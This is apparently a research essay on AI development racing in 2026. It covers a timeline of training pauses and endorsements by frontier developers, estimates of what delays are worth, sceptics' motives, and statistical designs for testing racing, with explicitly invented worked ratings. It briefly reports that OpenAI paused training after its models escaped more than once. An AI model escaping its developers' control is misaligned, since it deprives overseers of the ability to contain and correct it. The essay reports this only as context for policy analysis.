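| About 1 September | Anthropic | Discloses a pause in some training | No | None known | Several weeks of some training |
| 12 September | xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Endorse Amodei's call | Yes, for limits on speed | Yes, in words | AI shares fall the next week |
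| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its top models | No | None known | 11 days and an abandoned training run |
| 29 September | Six companies | Sign the White House Accord | Signed jointly | All sign together | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delays pretraining | No | OpenAI proposes safety principles but no delay | At least six weeks; over 100 staff moved |

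### What a six-week delay is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. In the model, Anthropic postpones one large training run, but its staff and existing AI systems keep finding better methods, which are ready when the run begins in January. A 42-day delay therefore sets back progress toward dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7% of that time, or about two to three days.

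A wait that applies to every new model causes a longer delay in the same simulations, because it recurs. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to five months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

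All these numbers are medians from a simulation with very uncertain inputs, and they would change if AI contributed less to research than assumed. The contrast between one postponed run and a repeated wait is more reliable than any single figure. It is also a problem for Amodei, because Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project may both be right, because they measure different things. If the next Claude reaches customers six weeks late, OpenAI and Google have six weeks to win them over, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay could lose Anthropic a good deal of business and still do little to slow AI. The delay's safety benefit depends mostly on what the reassigned staff achieve, which the estimate does not measure.

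### Suspicions about the motives

Sacks responded to the September endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the regulatory-capture argument in more detail. He believes Amodei's worries are sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of others. Karpf also distrusts the evaluators. He argues that if they earn far less than the staff they work beside, they will eventually apply for those jobs, and if the industry pays them just as well, they will not be independent.

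Anthropic's November delay is the best answer to Sacks's dare, because no law required it and no incident prompted it. OpenAI's second pause began only a week after his post but had an obvious separate cause. As for Karpf's charge, the legally required wait Amodei now proposes is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, so he is no longer asking only for what his company already does. A rule that binds every company would still hurt Anthropic less than adopting the same restraint alone, but that is the ordinary reason for wanting a rule and isn't evidence of bad faith.

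Other sceptics point to the stock market, since in September both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone his company's listing, whereas Altman did postpone OpenAI's. OpenAI's delay makes a purely financial explanation less likely in its case, though companies postpone listings for many reasons. Siddiqui noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training frees some chips for customers, so OpenAI would give up less by pausing than it seems.

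Anthropic had been listed for 11 days when it announced its delay. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If investors reward this kind of caution, a company needs little courage to announce it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of whether they do. The AI shares that fell in September did so after the whole industry talked of slowing, which is a much bigger change than a six-week delay by one company.

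The developers may also have had a political motive. The September endorsements came 52 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were pressing the House leadership to stay in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. The election cannot explain everything, since OpenAI first paused in August and Anthropic announced its delay after the vote. However, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks end around when the new Congress takes office.

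Another commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. A reply argued that an employee would expose the pretence. That is some reassurance, but embedded evaluators who could confirm the original schedule would provide more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complains that the sacrifice is absurdly small. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

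If the sceptics are right about elections and regulation, the companies are responding to a common pressure, as they would be if the cause were fear of AI. The sceptics doubt that the restraint will last once the pressure ends. A planned share sale, however, affects only the companies planning one, so it would appear as a sender effect.

### What the agreement between enemies suggests

Musk and Altman had been on opposite sides of a trial that spring, and Amodei had left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, yet they agreed within three hours. This counts against the idea that restraint depends mainly on good relations within each pair, and fits the idea that the companies were responding to shared pressure. Martin lists causes that affected every company, including the Hugging Face breach, attempts to use Claude for research that could help in making biological weapons, and accumulating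 warnings from scientists.

The order of events also supports a common cause. Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff and postponed OpenAI's listing before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not merely replying to it.

Musk's reasons are less clear. He had stayed out of the industry's other recent appeals but endorsed this one within an hour. Greater alarm by September may explain the change, but this appeal also came from Amodei, whom Musk had come to admire and whose company was renting his data centre. Altman's idea had become public the day before, and Musk is not known to have welcomed it. If Musk was more willing to agree with Amodei than with Altman, that would be a pair effect. The comparison is weak, though, because Altman's idea appeared in a news report about a staff meeting, while Amodei made his appeal in a 3,800-word essay.

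Agreement in words is also the easiest kind for enemies to reach, because it doesn't require them to trust each other. Their actions afterwards differed. OpenAI paused twice after escapes. Anthropic paused once after incidents and once without any. Google DeepMind and xAI are not known to have paused training in these months, although both of their leaders had endorsed Amodei's call.

This pattern fits an explanation based on developers' general characteristics, especially a sender effect in which Anthropic is more willing than others to slow down unprompted. But Google and xAI may have had no comparable incidents, or may have disclosed fewer. Nobody knows how Google would have responded to a breach like OpenAI's, so the fact that it didn't pause does not prove that it is less cautious.

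Anthropic may also influence all its rivals at once, which would be a receiver effect. Amodei believes that a leading company pulls others toward safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety practices still fall far short, so spreading them does not make up for the extra speed.

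### The search for a pause that answered a rival

A pair effect would be easiest to see if one developer had paused in response to a particular rival but had not responded when others did the same. Anthropic's summer pause comes closest to meeting the first condition. Nolan calls the two companies bitter rivals and thinks they were competing to look more attuned to safety.

The dates do not support much more than that. Anthropic had its own incidents in July, and the pause of several weeks that it disclosed around 1 September may well have begun before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. Perhaps only the disclosure was a response to OpenAI, and even that could be a coincidence. OpenAI announced its two training pauses on 18 August and 25 September. If Anthropic had disclosed its two slowdowns on random days in the 104 days from 18 August to 30 November, the chance that at least one would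 fall within 15 days after an OpenAI announcement is 1 − (74/104)², or about 49%.

Anthropic's second slowdown is no better a candidate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic could slow down for six weeks without losing ground because safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as long. But OpenAI's two known training pauses add up to only about three and a half weeks, and the first covered only some training. If Anthropic did take OpenAI's delays into account, it was using an opportunity rather than returning a favour, and it would have had the same opportunity if Google had been delayed instead.

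The two companies have had clearer exchanges, but these involved information and proposals. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Developers rarely publish such data. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits on this loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, releasing Anthropic's own curve and describing this as "responding in kind".

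This is a substantive response to a named rival. It disclosed information that competitors could use, and it could make a later agreement easier to check. But it did not slow development, and the proposed limit has weaknesses. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help, but they think developers could game it and prefer other ways of slowing down.

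### Why the three kinds of step need separate counts

No developer is known to have paused because a rival had. OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in almost all of these events, often within days of each other, which could suggest that they were matching each other's restraint, but the events were of three different kinds. Three rival leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's call on 12 September. Two companies paused training a total of three times after incidents involving their own models. One company delayed training without an incident.

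Endorsements should be counted separately from actual restraint because they require little of a company and several companies can make them at once. Counting them as restraint would make it appear that Google DeepMind and xAI slowed down along with the others, and would make shared pressure look stronger than it was.

Pauses after a company's own incidents would probably have happened without any rival. They also depend on how often a developer's models misbehave, and whether the developer notices and tells anyone. If each pause counted as a sign of caution, developers with more accidents would look more cautious. OpenAI, for example, has two such pauses partly because its models escaped more than once. Counting these pauses as responses to rivals would also be misleading, because it would imply that two companies were reacting to each other when they had separate problems.

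Only a developer's response to a rival is direct evidence of pair effects. Identifying such a response requires the dates of both the decision and the announcement, and companies seldom publish the date of the decision. Researchers must also compare the response with how the same developer responded to another developer. Google has not yet publicly announced a training pause to which OpenAI or Anthropic could respond.

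## How to test which factors predict racing

Developers took too few comparable steps in 2026 for anyone to separate the effects of their characters, their relationships and shared pressure. Confident claims are still common. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that when competitors announce breakthroughs, other developers respond with their own releases, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". That may be true, but researchers need to establish such effects in the setting they are assessing, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues. Evidence from outside AI is also limited. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) names only three notable earlier empirical studies of innovation races.

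A test needs a measure of racing, a record of how each developer treats each of the others, and a way to tell causes from coincidences.

### What to count as racing

A good measure of racing would capture both speed and its cost to safety. No available measure does this well.

The time between releases is the easiest measure to collect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table with each model's developer, release date and capability score. But Segreto points out in *The Release Clock* that developers used to save their improvements for an annual flagship model and now release them in smaller updates. A developer that splits one large release into four shortens the time between releases without making faster progress. Researchers could weight each release by its gain in capability, but the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence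 interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals about half a year's progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Testing time, such as how many days outside testers have with a finished model, measures the trade-off between speed and safety more directly, but developers rarely publish it. A short test may also be efficient, as OpenAI argued in 2025, and a small update needs less testing than a new flagship. Researchers should therefore compare releases with similar gains in capability, and count testers' working hours as well as days.

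A count of waived safeguards would record how often a developer releases or uses a model without meeting its own safety rules. This measures reductions in safety directly, but a developer with no strict rules would get a perfect score because it has nothing to waive. Judging every developer against the same list of safeguards would fix that problem, but the count would still miss waivers that developers keep private.

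The share of computing power that a developer spends on making models more capable is the best indicator of its priorities. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wants other frontier developers to measure this too, and considers computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. But one company's estimate for one week can't show whether it races harder than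 its rivals.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to collect comparable figures. Each company would log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In an example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of all computing power and other research takes 4%. A company could cheat by labeling capabilities work as other research or by renting computing power that it leaves out of the log. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. Percentages also don't measure how much research a company does. A developer that uses 30% of a large supply of computing power for capabilities research does more of it than one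 that uses 90% of a supply a tenth as large.

Pretraining loss can show changes of pace inside a company that release dates miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI published in November. It finds that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The faster fall could be due to haste or to better methods.

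Loss is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per piece (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Differences in training data also affect loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss doesn't capture later stages of training either. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a summary of Kaplan's reply to OpenAI. Loss is therefore most useful for comparing a developer's models with its own earlier ones.

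All these measures describe a developer as a whole. To rate its conduct toward one rival, researchers would have to collect acts aimed at that rival, such as dropping a safeguard and naming the rival as the reason. At least two people could then score the acts independently from 0 to 10, with company names hidden where possible so that a famous feud doesn't influence the scores. According to *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), such a study has to pair each developer with several rivals and each rival with several developers, and the same developers have to appear in both roles.

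### A worked split for four developers

The following ratings are invented. Each row shows how hard one developer races against each of the others.

| Developer | Toward A | Toward B | Toward C | Toward D | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.00 |
| B | 7 | – | 2 | 4 | 4.33 |
| C | 4 | 9 | – | 3 | 5.33 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | – | 3.33 |
| **Average received** | 4.33 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

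The overall average is 5. For four developers, the formula of the social relations model becomes

sender effect = 9/8 × average given + 3/8 × average received − 3/2 × overall average.

For A this gives 7.875 + 1.625 − 7.5 = 2. Swapping "given" and "received" gives the receiver effect:

| Developer | Sender effect | Receiver effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 |

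B's average level of racing toward the other developers is only 4.33, yet its sender effect is zero. The average is low because B cannot race against itself, so it leaves out the developer that provokes the most racing.

Subtracting the overall average and the two general tendencies from a rating leaves the pair effect plus error. A and C both race against B at 9. For A the remainder is 9 − 5 − 2 − 2 = 0, so A races against B exactly as much as expected, given how much A races against others and how much others race against B. For C the remainder is 9 − 5 − 0 − 2 = 2. The largest remainder is for D toward C, where the rating is only average, at 5, but is 3 points higher than the general tendencies predict.

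These remainders are based on very little information. The twelve ratings are used to estimate one overall average, three sender effects and three receiver effects. The fourth effect of each kind follows from the other three, because each set adds up to zero. That leaves five degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information, for pair effects and error together. With *n* developers, *n*² − 3*n* + 1 degrees of freedom are left, which is 19 for six developers.

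The sender and receiver effects are also unreliable. In this example, the correction for small groups that Kenny describes reduces the variance of the sender effects from 2.67 to 0.75 and of the receiver effects from 2 to 0.08. A's apparent habit of racing against everyone could therefore mostly reflect its particular relations with three rivals. The corrected variance can even be negative, in which case researchers usually treat it as zero.

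Mutual feuds are also harder to detect in a small group. Suppose every rating among four developers is 3, except that A and B race against each other at 9. The formulas give A and B a remainder of only 2, because the other 4 points of the feud are counted in the overall average and the general tendencies of A and B. They also give C and D a remainder of 2, although C and D have no feud. In general, the fraction of a mutual feud that remains as a pair effect is (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This is one third for four developers, three fifths for six and about 90% for 22. For three developers it is zero, so a study limited to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not detect a mutual feud between two of them by this method.

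### What a second round of ratings adds

Researchers can separate pair effects from error by repeating the ratings. Here are the remainders from the example, each followed by an invented remainder from six months later:

| Developer | Toward A | Toward B | Toward C | Toward D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0, then 1 | −1, then −2 | 1, then 1 |
| B | 2, then 0 | – | −2, then −1 | 0, then 1 |
| C | −1, then 2 | 2, then 0 | – | −1, then −2 |
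| D | −1, then −2 | −2, then −1 | 3, then 3 | – |

The remainders from the two rounds correlate at 0.6, so about 60% of their variance is stable across rounds and counts as pair effects, and about 40% is error. D's hostility toward C recurs in the second round, but C's apparent grudge against B does not.

Some of that apparent error could be real change, since relations between two companies can improve within six months. Having two people rate every relation at both dates would help distinguish error from change. If they disagree about a relation in the same month, at least one of them has made an error, but if both report that it improved between the two dates, it probably did.

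Repeated ratings can also reveal pressure on all developers. If the overall average rose from 5 to 7, developers would on average be racing harder, unless the raters had just started giving higher scores for the same behavior. *Tackling Longitudinal Round-Robin Data* extends the social relations model to repeated ratings, so researchers can examine which component changes over time and what predicts the change.

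### Network regression

The split shows where differences lie but not what explains them. A network regression asks which measured factors predict how hard one developer races against another. Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, uses the equation

*yᵢⱼ* = *βxᵢⱼ* + *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *uᵢvⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*.

*yᵢⱼ* is developer *i*'s rating toward developer *j*, and *xᵢⱼ* contains the measured factors, each with its own weight in *β*. Some factors would describe the sender *i*, such as whether it is listed on a stock exchange. Others would describe the receiver *j*, such as whether it lets outsiders test its models, or the pair, such as whether they share an investor and how far apart their models are. The terms *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the sender and receiver effects that these factors don't explain. *εᵢⱼ* is what remains for the pair, and the model allows it to be correlated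 with *εⱼᵢ*.

The product *uᵢvⱼ* captures patterns among three or more developers. The program estimates hidden characteristics for each developer, *u* for how it acts toward others and *v* for the behavior it attracts from them. It predicts more racing by developer *i* toward developer *j* when *uᵢ* matches *vⱼ*. This term could detect a bloc of companies that depend on the same government even if nobody had recorded the connection.

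Hoff's example, trade among 30 countries in 1990, shows why the sender and receiver terms matter. In an ordinary regression, which treats all 870 export figures as independent, countries whose citizens have more access to government are estimated to export more. The estimate is 0.015, about four times its standard error of 0.004. Adding the sender and receiver terms leaves the estimate unchanged but raises the standard error to 0.016, so the estimate is no longer good evidence of an effect. The effect of distance, which is measured for each pair of countries, remains very clear.

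The design's main weakness is that a similar study of 22 AI developers would have 462 ratings but only 22 cases for testing developers' own characteristics, such as whether listed companies race harder. Another problem is that the shares for senders, receivers and pairs depend on what else is in the model. In an example about who asks whom for advice at work, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) added the organisation chart and friendships as predictors, and the estimated differences between individuals grew. Researchers should therefore report these shares both with and without their chosen factors.

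### Responses to a rival's release or pause

An event study could test whether a developer responds differently depending on which rival has launched or paused a model. It would compare the developer's behaviour before and after the known date of each launch or pause, using the dates and scores in Epoch AI's table and testing times from the developers.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that A tests its next model for 6 days less than usual after a launch by B, but for only 2 days less after a launch by C. This looks like a special rivalry with B. But if the other developers cut 5 days after a launch by B and 1 day after a launch by C, A's pair effect is

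(6 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 0.

B's launches alarm everybody more than C's do, which is a receiver effect.

The main weakness is the small number of events. If testing times have a standard deviation of 10 days, a study needs 2 × 2.8² × (10/5)² releases, or about 63, in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-day difference. (The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance.) A developer with 12 notable releases a year would take more than ten years to make enough for both groups, and comparing it with other developers would require even more releases. Training pauses are much rarer than releases.

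A company may also pause after a rival does because it has learned about its own risks, rather than to reciprocate. In Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021), drug companies became more likely to drop a project after a competitor failed with the same technology in the same market, because they learned about their own chances from the failure. If OpenAI halts training after an accident and Google follows, Google may have learned that its own models could cause a similar accident. One check is whether Google responds just as strongly when the accident happens at a company it is on bad terms with.

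### Survey experiments with developers' staff

Researchers can use hypothetical scenarios instead of waiting for real events. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists believed a project faced. Scientists who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Because Hill and Stein assigned the level of competition at random, the project's difficulty can't explain the difference.

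A version for AI developers would test whether a rival's identity changes what their staff recommend. Each participant would read that a new model has shown a worrying ability in tests, that another company will release an equally strong model in three weeks, and that further tests would take six. The researchers would vary the other company's name at random and ask how long to delay. With staff from five developers and four possible rivals for each, there are 20 combinations. Getting 50 answers for each combination would require 250 people judging four scenarios each. The researchers could then estimate sender effects from the averages by employer and receiver effects from the averages by rival, leaving pair effects and error.

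A company's name suggests several things at once: "DeepSeek" brings to mind China, open weights and a model some months behind. The scenarios would therefore have to state the rival's position and safety record, and vary these separately from its name. The main weakness is that employees' answers can differ from their companies' decisions. Researchers and engineers may answer more cautiously than a chief executive with a launch date would act. Companies might also forbid their staff to take part.

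### Mergers, investments and new chief executives

A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange. Researchers can use it to study what happens to racing when one possible cause changes and most others stay the same. They would compare directed ratings from before and after the change, both for the companies involved and for companies it did not affect.

A new chief executive at developer B would be especially informative, because each explanation leads to a different pattern:

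| What drives the racing | What changes when B gets a new chief executive |
|---|---|
| The old chief executive raced against everyone | B's conduct toward all its rivals |
| Rivals distrusted the old chief executive | All rivals' conduct toward B |
| The old chief executive had a feud with A's | Conduct between A and B only |
| Common pressure | Very little |

An investment by one developer in another tests whether racing depends on which two developers are involved. If a shared financial interest reduces racing, the investor should begin to race less against that company than against comparable rivals. A merger removes a competitor, so if the number of rivals matters, companies outside the merger should also slow down.

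*The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that quarterly pressure from investors leaves listed companies little time for long safety work. Researchers could test this by comparing Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, with OpenAI, which postponed its own listing. If the claim is right, Anthropic's testing times should shrink more after its listing than OpenAI's do over the same months.

The main weakness of this design is that such changes rarely happen at random. Companies invest where relations are already good, and boards replace chief executives when a company is losing. Hill and Stein had a better comparison group, publicly funded scientists whose mission was to determine many different protein structures. These scientists had less reason to hurry, because only about 20% of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures.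 If difficult proteins had caused the poor quality, both groups' structures should have been equally affected. No frontier AI developer is similarly free of commercial pressure.

### Common shocks, reversed causes and missing data

Two developers that speed up in the same month may seem to be copying each other when both have just gained access to the same new chips. *Racing to Invest?*, by Cockburn and Henderson, used internal data on the research programmes of ten major drug companies and found that rivals' investments were only weakly related once it accounted for new scientific opportunities open to all of them. A study of AI developers should likewise compare each developer's response to a rival with what uninvolved companies did in the same weeks.

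Racing can also affect relations between developers. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude when the two were already competing hard, so a regression that used the cutoff to explain their racing would have the order backwards. Measuring relations long before the racing they are supposed to predict reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because companies can fall out over a contest that both see coming.

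Secrecy is harder to deal with, since developers conceal the most when they are racing hardest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Pachocki (2026) admits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. A data set built from voluntary disclosures would therefore overrepresent periods and companies with less racing.

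An evaluator with access to several developers' confidential data could calculate the results and publish only the estimates. Competitors sometimes give outsiders such data, as the ten drug companies did. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing, so an evaluator should start collecting them before any agreement.

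With few developers and many possible explanations, at least one factor is likely to seem to predict racing by chance. Suppose three of six developers share some trait, such as having outside investors. The chance that these three happen to be either the three that race hardest or the three that race least is 2 in 20, or 10%. A researcher who tries ten unrelated traits of this kind has a 65% chance of finding at least one such perfect match. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a few factors in advance and reporting the results for all of them, including those that don't predict racing.

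Events in 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have a special relationship, but those events cannot also confirm it. A fair test would use later events or companies not involved in the original ones. Six Chinese developers, for example, would supply 30 directed ratings, though these developers might differ from American ones in ways that matter.

### Predictions to register in advance

Researchers can guard against hindsight bias by publishing their predictions and methods before they see the data. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, the idea in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful, came from a later search through the results. It was not one of the main registered predictions, so it is worth testing again on real developers.

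These predictions would suit data from 2027 onward:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender effects | A developer that cuts testing after one rival's launch does the same after similar launches by other rivals | It responds to one rival and ignores similar launches by the rest |
| Receiver effects | One developer's launches lead most others to cut testing by more than equally strong launches from elsewhere do | Only one competitor reacts more strongly to that developer |
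| Pair effects | A treats B and C more differently than other developers do, and still does a year later | The difference disappears in the second year, or other developers show the same one |
| Common pressure | After a public scare or a new law, developers slow down even if they had no incident and no dealings with one another | Only the developer that had the incident slows down |
| Falling behind | A developer cuts testing after a rival's unexpected launch widens the gap between them | Its testing time stays the same or grows |

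The prediction about falling behind refers to a rival's unexpected launch because a developer may otherwise be behind because of its own caution. An unexpected launch changes the gap between the two developers without changing the habits of the one that falls behind.

More than one explanation can be right, so each prediction needs a separate test. Impatience and competition could also both drive the same company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates them in theory, and researchers could do so in practice by observing how a developer responds when its closest competitor drops out or falls far behind. A developer that was racing for the prize should slow down, while an impatient one should keep the same pace.

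The registration should also state the smallest difference that would matter, such as three days of testing, and how many events the study needs to detect it. If too few events occur, the result is inconclusive and should not count as evidence against pair effects, which need the most data to detect.
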